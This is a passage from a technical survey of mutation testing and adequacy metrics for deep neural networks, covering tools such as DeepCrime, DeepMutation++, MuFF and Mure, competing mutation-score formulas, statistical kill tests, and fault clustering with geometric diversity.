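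The catalogue yielded 27 operators. Two other published collections of bugs added five and three, for a total of 35. DeepCrime implements 24 of them. Ten of the other 11 alter the network's layers, for example by changing the number of neurons. Such changes can crash the network or require further changes elsewhere in it.

Several operators damage the training data. One gives random wrong labels to a chosen percentage of a class. Another removes an equal percentage of each class. A third copies inputs from one common class and labels the copies as another, so that near-identical inputs have conflicting labels. Other operators change the training settings. One lowers the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so training may end before the network has learned enough. Others remove or replace a layer's activation function. The loss function operator replaces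 the measure of error that training minimises with one the developer did not choose.

DeepCrime makes these changes by rewriting the training program. For instance, to change the number of times training goes through the data, it finds the command that starts training and replaces that number. This is still mutation of source code, but the rules are specific to training programs, so fewer mutants crash or do nothing.

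### Finding settings that are neither too weak nor too strong

An operator that removes training data needs to be told what percentage to remove. Removing too little has no measurable effect, and removing too much ruins the network. DeepCrime looks for the lowest percentage that has a detectable effect, using a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range.

Suppose the effect becomes detectable when 20% of the training data is missing. DeepCrime first removes the maximum, 99%, and detects an effect. It detects one again at 49.5% and 24.75%, but not at 12.4%. The threshold must therefore lie between 12.4% and 24.75%. DeepCrime continues within that range and detects no effect at 18.6% but detects one at 21.7%. The remaining gap of about three percentage points is within the five-point precision that Humbatova and colleagues chose, so the search ends with 21.7%. By default, DeepCrime trains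 the network 20 times at each setting to separate the fault's effect from chance variation in training. The six settings therefore take 120 training runs, plus 20 of the original network for comparison.

Binary search works only if a higher setting always does more damage. This isn't true of the batch size, the number of inputs the network processes before each weight update, so the researchers tried a quarter, half, twice and four times the original value. For operators that choose from a list, such as a list of loss functions, DeepCrime tries every option.

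Whether a setting counts as detectable also depends on the images used to check it. Humbatova and colleagues found that 97% of the range was detectable on their digit classifier, both for removing data and for changing labels. This implies that the search found an effect at about 3%, the lowest setting it could reach. Jahangirova and Tonella had needed to remove 25% of the data to detect an effect on a digit classifier with apparently the same design. One likely reason is that DeepCrime's search measures accuracy on the training images, which the fault affects directly, while the earlier study used separate test images.

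### Equivalent, trivial and redundant mutants

Even with well-chosen settings, some mutants tell a tester nothing about the test set:

- An equivalent mutant gives the same output as the original on every input, so no test can kill it. In ordinary code, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in a function that returns the larger of two numbers has no effect. In a network, blocking a neuron that is never active has none either.
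- A trivial mutant is one that almost any input kills, such as a network trained on 1% of its data.
- A redundant mutant adds nothing to another one, because every input that kills the other mutant also kills it.

Equivalent mutants lower the mutation score however good the tests are, while trivial and redundant ones inflate it. All three waste computing time.

Humbatova and colleagues looked for all three among DeepCrime's mutants in five systems, which recognised digits, identified speakers, recommended films, steered a car and estimated where a person was looking. They could apply 20 of the 24 operators to at least one system. Two of these, removing the validation data and changing the dropout rate (the share of neurons that training switches off at random), had no detectable effect on any system. The researchers called a mutant trivial if the inputs that the original handled correctly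 and the mutant was likely to fail on made up at least 90% of the training set. Only 13 of 670 settings met this definition, and 12 of those came from changing the loss function.

Redundancy was much more common. On the digit classifier, 38 of 75 detectable mutants were redundant, often because of extreme settings such as removing 99% of the training data. On the steering network, 37 of 40 were redundant, but only seven were when one mutant that was very hard to kill was excluded.

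DeepMutation++ uses two simpler filters, which Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe. It first discards any mutant whose accuracy is below 90% of the original network's. If the original is 98% accurate, a mutant must be at least 88.2% accurate to be kept. Then, for each test set, it discards any mutant killed by more than 20% of the inputs. These filters remove badly damaged mutants, but an exact copy of the original would pass both. To remove mutants that are probably equivalent to the original, a tester can run all the training data through every mutant and discard those that no input kills.

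The 20% ceiling makes it risky to compare scores between test sets, because the filter may keep different mutants for each set. Suppose a mutant fails on 15% of the images in an easy test set and on 25% of those in a harder one. The filter keeps the mutant for the easy set, where it counts as killed, and discards it for the harder set, which exposed the fault more often. Using the same mutants for every test set would avoid this.

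### What the mutants cost

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared how long the two approaches take on LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, trained on MNIST. On the same samples of training images, DeepMutation++ took less than 49 minutes and DeepCrime took more than 123 hours, over 150 times as long. These times include making the mutants and running the images through them. They made the comparison only once because of the computing time it required, so the ratio could be quite different for other networks.

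The difference comes mainly from training. To evaluate DeepCrime on their five systems, Humbatova and colleagues trained networks 13,400 times. Storage can also be a problem. One of the two parts of their archive, *DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ mutations for MNIST* (2021), takes up 49.2 gigabytes, though it covers only one digit classifier.

Post-training mutants take little compute to make, but a tester still has to run them. Humbatova and colleagues generated 400 DeepMutation++ mutants per operator to get stable scores. Running these on 10,000 test images takes four million predictions per operator.

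### Testing fewer mutants

Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) tried two ways of reducing the number of runs in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*. One, neuron clustering, groups neurons in the same layer that have similar weights and mutates each group as a unit. With three operators, a layer of 50 neurons normally gives 150 mutants, but it gives only 30 if the groups average five neurons each.

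Across eight small networks, this cut testing time by an average of 69.77% but inflated mutation scores by an average of 26.84%, so a true score of 0.50 would become about 0.63. The scores are probably too high because mutating five neurons together does more damage than mutating one, which makes the mutants easier to kill.

Mutant clustering takes the full set of single-neuron mutants and groups those with similar locations and weights. It then tests one randomly chosen mutant from each group and assigns its result to the others. Testing time fell by 35.31% on average, with an average score error of 1.96%. The error figure understates how far off individual scores were because, as Lyons and Ghanbari acknowledge, errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Both averages also cover ten settings for each method, from heavy grouping to almost none, so they don't describe what a tester would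 get from any one setting.

### Reusing shared calculations

A later method avoids errors in the score altogether. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Mure that stores and reuses intermediate results. If a mutant's first change is in its fourth layer, its first three layers match the original's and produce the same activations. Mure runs those layers once for each test input, saves their output, and feeds it directly into the fourth layer of every such mutant.

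For a group $C$ of mutants with the same unchanged early layers $P$, ordinary testing runs $P$ once per mutant, and Mure runs it once in total. The saving for each test input is

$$(|C| - 1) \times cost(P)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of mutants in the group. Suppose a network has five layers that each take one unit of time, and ten mutants first differ from it in the fourth layer. Ordinary testing takes 50 units. Mure takes three units for the shared layers and two for the rest of each mutant, or 23 in total, which saves 27 units. If the mutants had changes in the first layer, there would be nothing to reuse.

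In some networks, a late layer also receives data directly from a much earlier one. Mure therefore maps the connections between layers and saves the output of every unchanged layer that a later part of the mutant uses. Ghanbari and colleagues proved that reusing these saved outputs does not change the mutants' outputs, and so leaves the mutation score the same. The proof covers operators that keep the network's structure, such as fuzzing weights or blocking neurons, but not those that add or delete layers.

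The table shows the time saved and the error in the mutation score for Mure and two approximate methods, DM# and BSS, on seven networks. DM# groups mutants that behave similarly and tests representatives of each group. BSS runs only the test inputs near the boundary between classes.

| Method | Average time saved | Lowest and highest saving by network | Average score error | Largest error observed |
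|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mure | 44.54% | 16.29% to 75.57% | 0 | 0 |
| DM# | 63.59% | 23.67% to 88.91% | 3.29% | 12.88% |
| BSS | 88.97% | 64.46% to 97.27% | 4.99% | 19.13% |

BSS is a good choice for a quick estimate, but its error of up to 19% could easily reverse the ranking of two similar test sets, so Mure is better for close comparisons. Mure's times include grouping the mutants and storing results.

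Mure saves less when each mutant has more changes, because at least one change is then more likely to be in an early layer. On small image classifiers, it saved roughly 40% to 65% with 1% of neurons mutated, and still more than 20% with 5% mutated. Ghanbari and colleagues could not test higher percentages, because DeepMutation's quality filter rejected so many mutants that the generator ran for days without producing any. They ran all experiments on CPUs and warn that rounding differences on GPUs could slightly change the scores.

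Mure can't save much computation for DeepCrime because retraining normally changes the weights in every layer, so a pre-training mutant has no unchanged early layers to reuse. Mutant clustering could reduce the number of retrained networks that a tester has to run, but only after they have been trained.

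## Deciding when a mutant is detected and computing the score

In ordinary software, it is easy to tell whether a test detects a mutant because a program normally returns the same output for the same input. For neural networks, researchers disagree about what counts as a detection and how to turn detections into a score, so two papers can report different quantities as the "mutation score" of the same test set.

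### Three formulas for one test set

In most definitions, an input kills a mutant if the original network classifies it correctly and the mutant does not. The simplest score is the share of mutants that at least one input in the test set $T$ kills:

$$MS_{any} = \frac{|\{m \in M : \text{some } t \in T \text{ kills } m\}|}{|M|}$$

Here $M$ is the set of mutants. Ma and colleagues rejected this formula for DeepMutation because a large test set kills nearly everything. With 10,000 images, a mutant survives only if it is right on every single image that the original gets right. They counted pairs of mutants and classes instead. A test set kills class $c$ of a mutant if it contains an image of class $c$ that kills the mutant:

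$$MS_{class} = \frac{\sum_{m \in M} |\text{classes of } m \text{ that } T \text{ kills}|}{|M| \times |C|}$$

where $C$ is the set of all classes. The third formula starts from single inputs. The killing score of an input is the share of mutants whose output differs from that of the original network $N$, and Humbatova and colleagues averaged it over the test set:

$$MS_{avg} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{|\{m \in M : m(t) \neq N(t)\}|}{|M|}$$

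Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give a small case in which the formulas come apart. The test set has four digits, all of which the original network classifies correctly, and there are two mutants:

| Digit | First mutant | Second mutant | Killing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 7 | right | wrong | 0.5 |

Both mutants misclassify at least one input, so the first score is 1. The first mutant misclassifies inputs from two classes (3 and 5) and the second from three, which makes 5 of 20 mutant-class pairs, or 0.25. The average killing score is 0.75.

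The low class-based score could not have exceeded 0.3, because the test set contains only three of the ten classes. This limit is somewhat reasonable, since a test set with no zeros can't reveal a failure on zeros. But a low score may be due mostly to missing classes rather than to how demanding the images are.

The average has a different weakness, because adding inputs can lower it even though the larger test set detects everything the smaller one did. If the tester adds four clearly written digits of the same classes, which both mutants get right, the first two scores stay the same but the average halves to 0.375. For a single mutant, the average is the score that Vekariya and colleagues used, which was close to the mutant's error rate. A test set scores high only if most of its inputs each kill most of the mutants. The complete test sets in Humbatova and colleagues' experiments scored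 between 0.059 and 0.334.

### Networks that differ without any fault

All three formulas assume that a wrong answer from the mutant comes from the planted fault. This is often false for a pre-training mutant, because the tester has to train a new network, and chance affects its initial weights, the order of the training data and which neurons dropout switches off. The boundary between two classes ends up in a slightly different place after each run, so an ambiguous digit classified as a 4 in one run may be classified as a 9 in the next.

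*MUFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), which presents a newer post-training tool, shows the size of this effect. The researchers trained 20 digit classifiers with the same program and data, then applied an operator that removes a layer. In this network design, the operator could only remove dropout layers, which do nothing after training, so the mutants behaved exactly like the originals. Even so, some of the 20 networks classified about 600 training images (0.99%) correctly while others got them wrong. Any of these images could be mistaken for a kill if a tester compared two of the networks.

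A post-training mutant avoids this problem if the tester compares it with the network it was copied from, but the operator still picks neurons at random. When Kim and colleagues applied the sign-reversing operator twice to one digit classifier, the two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. Mutants made from two separately trained classifiers differed by 63 points.

### A statistical test for kills

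Jahangirova and Tonella proposed comparing groups of networks instead of single ones. The tester trains the original several times, does the same for the mutant, and measures every network's accuracy on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if the difference between the groups is statistically significant ($p < 0.05$) and large enough relative to the ordinary variation between runs. They measured the second condition with Cohen's $d$, which must be at least 0.2:

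$$d = \frac{|\bar a_{original} - \bar a_{mutant}|}{s}$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between the mean accuracies divided by $s$, the standard deviation within the groups. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, found that one MNIST classifier had a mean accuracy of 99.15% with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. If a mutant averaged 99.09% with the same standard deviation, $d$ would be 1. With 20 networks in each group, the difference would be significant and the mutant would count as killed, although it misclassifies only about six more images out of 10,000.

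Humbatova and colleagues kept the test for DeepCrime, with 20 runs per group, and raised the minimum effect size to 0.5. The higher minimum makes almost no difference, because in a standard comparison of two groups of 20 accuracies, $d$ has to reach about 0.64 for the result to be significant. For the MNIST classifier, a $d$ of 0.64 corresponds to an accuracy difference of about four images in 10,000.

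The obvious alternative is a fixed threshold, such as a drop of one percentage point. Jahangirova and Tonella tried thresholds of one, five and ten points and found them inconsistent. When they removed a growing share of the zeros from the MNIST training data, the statistical test detected the fault once 75% were gone. The one-point threshold detected nothing until 99% were gone, and then only in 21 of 25 runs. The ten-point threshold never detected it, even with no zeros left, which is understandable because only about a tenth of the digits are zeros. With random wrong labels in CIFAR-10, the one-point threshold sometimes counted a mutant as killed at settings where the statistical test found no reliable effect.

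Still, one advantage of a threshold in percentage points is that it specifies an amount of damage somebody might care about. The statistical test detects any change that stands out from the noise, and in a very stable network even a trivial change can stand out.

It also takes a lot of computation. Jahangirova and Tonella generated 23,760 mutated networks for five systems and had to train 16,300 of them. They argue that safety-critical systems justify this much computation.

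DeepCrime combines the test with a fourth formula for the score. For each operator, it calculates the share of settings killed by the training data that the test set also kills. Suppose an operator removes part of the training data. The training data kill the mutant when at least 5% is removed, but the test set kills it only when at least 25% is removed. The maximum is 99%, so the score is (0.99 − 0.25)/(0.99 − 0.05) = 0.79. The overall score is the average over operators. DeepCrime uses the training data as the standard because the network should be most sensitive to the inputs it learned from. It excludes settings at which the training data don't kill the mutant, because those mutants are probably equivalent to the original.

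### How likely a kill is

The test might give a different result on another set of 20 networks. Tambon and colleagues measured how often this happens with DeepCrime's operator for removing training data. They trained 200 normal MNIST classifiers and 200 for each of five settings of the operator, then repeatedly drew 20 from each group and applied the test. The first column shows the results for normal classifiers compared with other normal classifiers.

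| Training data removed | None | 3.12% | 9.29% | 12.38% | 18.57% | 30.93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that reported a kill | 6% | 13% | 45% | 47% | 85% | 100% |

They present the 6% as a flaw, but it is close to the 5% false alarm rate that a significance level of 0.05 allows by design. It matters mainly when there are many mutants, because five or six out of every 100 harmless ones would count as killed. The middle columns are more troubling, because at 9.29%, two testers who each trained their own networks would agree only about half the time.

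Each step of DeepCrime's binary search depends on whether the test set kills a mutant. Using the trained networks that Humbatova and colleagues had published, Tambon and colleagues found that the test set killed the mutant with 9.29% of the data removed, missed the one with 12.38%, and killed the one with 18.57%. If the training data detect the fault from 3%, the score is 0.93 when the search ends at 9.29% and 0.84 when it ends at 18.57%.

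Their alternative, probabilistic mutation testing, estimates the probability $\pi$ that the test reports a kill. It draws 20 normal and 20 mutated networks, records whether the test reports a kill, and repeats this $N$ times. If $k$ of the trials are kills and every value of $\pi$ was equally plausible beforehand, then Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi \sim Beta(1 + k,\ 1 + N - k)$$

This is a curve showing how plausible each value of $\pi$ is. With 45 kills in 100 trials, its mean is 46/102, or about 0.45. The result also depends on which 200 networks were available, so the method resamples them 100 times and averages the curves. It then measures the average curve's distance from two ideal curves, one for a mutant the test always kills and one for a mutant it never kills. The ratio of these distances is above 1 if the average is closer to the always-killed curve. Tambon and colleagues suggest counting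 the mutant as killed only if the ratio is at least about 1.15.

This changes scores a great deal. Their paper lists ten MNIST mutants, five with missing data and five with a different activation function. The ordinary test kills eight of them, but only three count as killed with a cut-off of 1.15, so the mutation score falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

The stricter verdict isn't obviously better. Removing 18.57% of the data is a real fault that the test detects in 85% of trials, but its ratio is only 1.05, so it doesn't count as detected. This is partly because the distance measure is close to its maximum for any two curves that barely overlap, which keeps the ratio near 1 for a wide range of probabilities. The estimated probability seems more informative than the ratio. Tambon and colleagues derived the scale from their own results and concede that its intermediate levels might seem arbitrary.

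The method requires 200 trained networks per mutant, ten times as many as DeepCrime uses. The 670 settings in DeepCrime's evaluation would need 134,000 training runs. The method also assumes that the 200 networks are representative of all those the program could produce. In the experiments, the error from this assumption was fairly small with 190 networks, but it was larger for mutants of medium strength, the ones whose verdicts are in doubt.

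### Sensitivity to a weaker test set

A common way to compare scores is to weaken a test set deliberately and check whether each score drops. Jahangirova and Tonella split test data into an easy and a difficult set of equal size. The difficult set contained the images that the network got wrong or predicted with less confidence. They also drew random samples of 5% and 50% of the test data. The table gives neuron coverage and mutation score in percent.

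| Network | Neuron coverage, easy → difficult | Mutation score, easy → difficult | Mutation score, 5% → 50% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first | 53 → 53 | 33 → 70 | 54 → 76 |
| MNIST, second | 47 → 42 | 50 → 60 | 60 → 80 |
| CIFAR-10, first | 35 → 34 | 40 → 45 | 33 → 50 |
| CIFAR-10, second | 43 → 43 | 25 → 48 | 65 → 57 |

The mutation score was higher for the difficult set every time, whereas neuron coverage didn't distinguish the easy sets from the difficult ones. According to the paper's text, larger samples also always scored higher, but the last row of its table is an exception. A larger sample can score lower when killing is defined statistically. If the outcome for the added images varies from run to run with or without the fault, they add noise to both groups and can hide a difference that was visible in the smaller sample.

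Humbatova and colleagues turned the idea into a measure called sensitivity, the relative drop in score from a strong test set to a weakened one:

$$Sensitivity = \frac{MS(strong) - MS(weak)}{MS(strong)}$$

The strong set was the ordinary test set. To weaken it for a classifier, they kept only the inputs that the network classified with a confidence of 1, which left 4,813 of the 10,000 MNIST images. For the two regression networks they selected inputs by how much the prediction error varied between trained copies. They then compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++:

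| System | DeepMutation++, weak → strong | Sensitivity | DeepCrime, weak → strong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.051 → 0.059 | 14% | 0.119 → 1.000 | 88% |
| Speaker recognition | 0.062 → 0.085 | 27% | 0.468 → 0.850 | 45% |
| Steering | 0.191 → 0.198 | 3% | 0.000 → 0.770 | 100% |
| Eye gaze | 0.277 → 0.334 | 17% | 0.622 → 0.925 | 33% |

DeepCrime was more sensitive on all four systems. Humbatova and colleagues suggest that this is because it imitates real faults and introduces them before training. However, they scored DeepMutation++ with the average killing score and DeepCrime with the statistical score relative to the training data. The statistical score uses a yes-or-no verdict for each mutant, which exaggerates small differences. If a mutant's effect is just above the detection limit on the strong test set and just below it on the weak one, the verdict changes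 from killed to not killed, while an average barely changes. The experiment therefore can't separate the quality of the mutants from the effect of the formula.

### MuFF

Kim and colleagues removed this confusion in the *MUFF* experiments by scoring every tool with DeepCrime's formula. They also gave DeepMutation++'s operators a binary search for good settings, which the original tool lacks. DeepCrime kept a large lead, so the formula doesn't explain it. MuFF, the tool Kim and colleagues built, scored higher than DeepCrime. The table gives the average sensitivity of each tool's operators in percent.

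| Tool | MNIST digits | Speaker recognition | Eye gaze | Steering | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMutation++ | 19.9 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 40.0 | 16.9 |
| DeepCrime | 84.6 | 46.9 | 26.3 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| MuFF | 100 | 91.5 | 28.9 | 88.8 | 77.3 |

MuFF's mean is 60 percentage points above that of DeepMutation++ and 25 above DeepCrime's.

Kim and colleagues suspected that the older post-training operators were too violent. Blocking a neuron or reversing its sign can wreck the network, and then even a weak test set notices. Gaussian fuzzing is gentler, but it can also reverse a weight's sign if the random change is large. It was the only one of these operators to reach a high sensitivity anywhere, with 97% on MNIST. MuFF's operators, called inhibitors, only ever shrink weights:

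$$w' = w \cdot (1 - \lambda)$$

The inhibition factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The weight inhibitor applies the formula to a random 5% of the weights, and the neuron inhibitor applies it to the outgoing weights of randomly chosen neurons. In the earlier blocking example, image P changed class once a weight of 2 fell below about 1.33, which happens under an inhibitor when $\lambda$ exceeds one third. A binary search can therefore look for the mildest change that is still detectable on the training data, whereas blocking always uses the maximum, $\lambda = 1$.

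MuFF also checks whether it has made enough copies of a mutant to trust the average result. It starts with 20 trained networks, makes one mutated copy of each, and calculates the relative standard error of their accuracy:

$$RSE = \frac{\sigma / \sqrt{k}}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over $k$ copies. If the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 20 points, 20 copies give an RSE of 5.6%. This is above the limit of 5%, so MuFF makes 20 more, and the RSE falls to 4.0%. If 100 copies aren't enough, it discards the setting and tries a milder one. On the steering network, the inhibitors needed 21 and 29 copies on average. Most of DeepMutation++'s operators needed more than 80 there, and many of their settings never became stable.

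On average, MuFF took 339 seconds to make a mutant and DeepCrime took 20,545 seconds, 61 times as long. The ratio ranged from 6 on MNIST to 132 on the eye-gaze network. DeepMutation++ took only 23 seconds, but it does none of these checks.

The sensitivity figures need some care because Kim and colleagues assume a sensitivity of 100% when the training data and the strong test set yield usable mutants and the weak set does not. This is reasonable when the weak set fails to kill stable mutants. But in their preliminary runs, some of the perfect scores on the eye-gaze and steering networks arose because no candidate mutant was stable, so there was nothing to measure. The averages also leave out operators that produced no usable mutants. DeepCrime's figure for the eye-gaze network, where MuFF led by less than three points, covers only three operators.

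### Sensitivity and real faults

A score is not much use for comparing test sets if it barely changes when a test set loses half of its images, including all the difficult ones. DeepMutation++'s original scoring is nearly this insensitive on the steering network. High sensitivity is harder to interpret because it depends on how the researchers weakened the test set.

For classifiers, the weakened test set leaves out the images that the network classified with a confidence below 1. These tend to be the images near the boundary between classes, which kill the most mutants. The share of such images in a test set could itself be used as a score, without any mutants. It is 52% for the full MNIST test set and zero for the weakened one, so its sensitivity is 100%. This would beat DeepCrime and match MuFF, but it would not be evidence that the score measures fault detection.

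Like the uncertainty rankings, the construction relies on the network being less confident when it is wrong. If a pedestrian detector misses people on an unlit crossing with a confidence of 1, those images stay in the "weak" test set, which can then expose the system's worst fault.

The kills in these experiments are all of mutants, and *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) describes the assumption that mutants behave like real faults as largely unverified for deep learning. *MUFF* gives a reason to take this seriously. Kim and colleagues compared the distributions of neuron activations and found that MuFF's mutants clearly differ from DeepCrime's, which imitate reported mistakes. They see this as a sign that MuFF adds a new kind of mutant, but it also means that the most sensitive tool produces mutants unlike those with the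 strongest case for being realistic.

### Using mutants to write and rank tests

A surviving mutant of a neural network rarely suggests what test is missing, whereas a surviving mutant of an ordinary program usually does. For example, if a classifier trained on a tenth of its data passes all the tests, the tester has little idea which image to add. *DEEPMETIS*, by Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), presents a program that automatically searches for images to add.

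DeepMetis needs a mutant that the test set fails to kill, several trained copies of it, and some inputs that the original network classifies correctly. It converts a digit into a set of curves, moves one of the points that define them, and turns the result back into an image. Editing curves instead of pixels helps keep the digit realistic. An evolutionary search favours images that bring the mutant copies closer to a mistake. To measure this, DeepMetis takes each copy's probability for the right class minus its highest probability for any wrong class, or −1 if the copy is already wrong, and adds up the results. The search also favours images unlike those it has saved. It saves an image only if the original network classifies it correctly and at least one mutant copy doesn't.

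With five copies of each mutant, DeepMetis raised the average score of a weakened MNIST test set from 2% to 89%, using about 19 new images per mutant. On the eye-gaze network, it raised the score from 29% to 68% with about 517 images. DLFuzz, an older tool that alters pixels, reached 85% on MNIST but needed 91 images, and a person might have to label all of them.

Riccio and colleagues had no collection of reproducible real faults, so they tested whether the generated images would help detect a fault not used in the search. They left out one mutant at a time, added the images generated for mutants from other operators, and checked whether the enlarged test set killed the omitted mutant. It did in 82% of runs overall, 90% for MNIST and 71% for eye gaze. This is better evidence than a higher score on the same mutants, but the omitted faults were still DeepCrime mutants rather than real faults.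 The eye-gaze test set also grew from 4,000 images to more than 8,000, and no control added as many ordinary images. The standard MNIST test set killed every mutant before the researchers removed its low-confidence images, so restoring those images would have worked at least as well. DeepMetis is more useful when a developer has no such images to restore.

Mutants can also help decide which inputs to label first. PRIMA, a tool from 2021, is based on the assumption that an input is more likely to expose an error if it kills many mutants and if small changes to the input alter the network's prediction. Here a kill means that the mutant's prediction differs from the original network's, so PRIMA can assess an input before anyone has labelled it. In the example with four digits, the 3 and the 5 that both mutants get wrong would come before the other two. PRIMA trains a ranking model to combine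 the results from different kinds of mutation rather than simply counting kills, so it needs some inputs that are already labelled.

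## Whether adequacy scores predict fault detection

An adequacy score is useful only if test sets with higher scores find more faults. Two studies from the University of Ottawa checked this using the same method of counting faults. When all the test sets were the same size, surprise coverage had almost no correlation with the number of faults found. When the sizes varied, surprise coverage, input distribution coverage and one version of the mutation score all correlated almost perfectly with it. Test set size may explain much of that correlation, because larger test sets both find more faults and reach more buckets, feature combinations and mutants.

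### From mispredictions to faults

In ordinary software, one mistake in the code can cause thousands of wrong outputs, so testers count the mistakes rather than the outputs. A neural network's mispredictions can't be traced to a faulty line of code. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) first tested whether coverage and diversity correlated with the share of mispredicted images. They found no significant correlation and suspected that redundant mispredictions were the reason. They then grouped similar mispredicted images and counted each group as one fault.

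Their method has four steps:

1. They run the training and test images through the network and keep every image it gets wrong. For one digit classifier, this gave 8,055 training images and 1,215 test images.
2. They describe each of these images by 512 features, which are activations from VGG-16, a large network trained on the photographs of ImageNet. They add the image's true class and the class that the network predicted.
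3. They compress this description to fewer dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
4. They look for clusters with HDBSCAN, which treats dense regions of points as clusters and isolated points as noise. Each cluster counts as one fault, and they discard the noise.

The team tried several combinations of UMAP and HDBSCAN settings, such as the minimum cluster size, and compared them partly by silhouette score. A point's silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. For example, $a=1$ and $b=4$ give 0.75. The final clusterings of six networks had silhouette scores from 0.64 to 0.75 and contained between 85 and 187 faults each.

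Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use the clusters to define the fault detection rate (FDR) of a test set $T$:

$$FDR(T) = \frac{|\{F_i \in F : T \text{ contains at least one input from } F_i\}|}{|F|}$$

Here $F$ is the set of fault clusters. The pedestrian detector that makes 15 mistakes at one unlit crossing and five unrelated mistakes has six faults. A test set that contains only ten of the crossing mistakes has an FDR of 1/6, or 17%, while one that contains a single crossing mistake and the five unrelated ones has an FDR of 100%.

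### How far to trust the clusters

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to repair the faults one at a time to check that each cluster had its own cause. For each of the ten largest clusters, they retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15%. They repeated this five times with different random splits. Before retraining, the networks had misclassified every image in the clusters. After retraining, one CIFAR-10 network classified an average of 67% of the held-out images correctly, and another 69%. On images from other clusters, they got only 28% and 30% right.

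The gap shows that the images in a cluster have something in common, but not necessarily the cause of their misclassification. They look alike and tend to share a true class and a wrong prediction, so training on some of them should help with the rest even if the errors had several causes. Some of the improvement on other clusters probably came from images close to a class boundary, which any retraining might have moved to the right side. The team doesn't report a control retrained on the original data alone, which would have shown how many images moved this way.

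The number of faults also depends on how finely the algorithm divides the errors. The digit classifier mentioned above made about 9,300 errors, which formed 85 clusters. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues trained a more accurate network of the same design, LeNet-5. It made only about 2,400 errors on its training data, but these formed 307 clusters. Different clustering settings are a more likely explanation for this than the better network having more than three times as many faults.

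Clustering discarded between 3% and 9% of the mispredicted test images as noise, and these may include the rarest faults. HDBSCAN would probably label the pedestrian detector's five one-off mistakes as noise because there are no similar mistakes around them. That would leave the detector with a single fault, so the test set with ten frames of the same crossing would get a perfect FDR. FDR also gives every cluster the same weight, whether it contains five harmless errors or 500 dangerous ones.

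Clustering mispredictions is still better than counting each one as a separate fault, and nobody has a complete list of a network's faults to use instead. But FDR is an estimate that depends on assumptions, so even a metric that predicts it perfectly may not predict how many of the network's actual faults a test set detects.

### Test sets of equal size

Aghababaeyan and colleagues were looking for a metric that needs only the test images and not the network. The most successful one they tried was geometric diversity (GD):

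$$GD(S) = \det(V_S V_S^\top)$$

Each row of the matrix $V_S$ contains the VGG-16 features of one image in the set $S$. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that these rows span, so it is higher when the images are less similar. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. Replacing the second image with a more similar one at (0.8, 0.6) lowers the score to 0.36, and two identical images score zero. In a preliminary check, GD rose steadily as the number of classes in a set of 100 images increased from one to ten.

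For the main experiment, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images) for each of the six networks. At each size, they correlated every metric with the number of faults found. This gave 30 correlations per metric:

| Metric | Significant positive correlations out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of image features | 10 |
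| *k*-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Surprise coverage from LSA (LSC) | 3 |
| Basic neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage from DSA (DSC) | 0 |

Surprise coverage did no better than the neuron counts it was meant to improve on. But with 60 test sets, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak relation. On four of the networks, the correlations for DSC ranged from −0.25 to 0.30. The p-value printed beside the 0.30 is 0.33, which would fit a correlation of about 0.13, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

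Geometric diversity correlated consistently but not strongly with fault counts, with correlations from 0.25 to 0.39 on the same four networks. If the scores and fault counts roughly follow bell curves, a tester who always chose the more diverse of two equally large test sets would pick the one that revealed more faults about 58% to 63% of the time.

The comparison may also favour GD, because GD and the fault clusters both use VGG-16 features. A set of images that is widely spread in those features could reach more clusters just because it is spread out. The team looked for this effect by clustering all the test images, including those the networks got right. On two networks, test sets that reached more of these general clusters did not find significantly more faults. This makes the simplest form of the problem less likely, but it is also some evidence against the idea that diversity finds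 faults, since a diverse test set is usually one that covers more kinds of image. Building the fault clusters from another network's features would be a more direct check.

It is also hard to see how GD could correlate with faults but not with mispredictions. One of the CIFAR-10 networks was wrong on 17% of the test images and had 187 fault clusters. A random set of 100 images would contain about 17 errors, which would come from about 16 different clusters if the clusters were equally common. At that size, counting faults is almost the same as counting errors. The clusters may be very uneven, in which case more errors would share a cluster, but the paper omits its preliminary results on mispredictions.

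GD took a third to a fifth as long as surprise coverage, but it isn't easy to use on a complete test set because the determinant becomes zero if two images have identical features or if there are more images than features. GD also has no maximum, so there is no target score at which to stop testing.

### Predicting fault detection with TEASMA

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues don't treat an adequacy score as a direct measure of fault detection. Their method, TEASMA, learns how to convert the score into an FDR for one particular network:

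1. It clusters the network's errors on the training data into faults.
2. It draws random subsets of the training data, 300 of each size, and keeps adding sizes until the subsets' FDRs span almost the whole range from 0 to 1.
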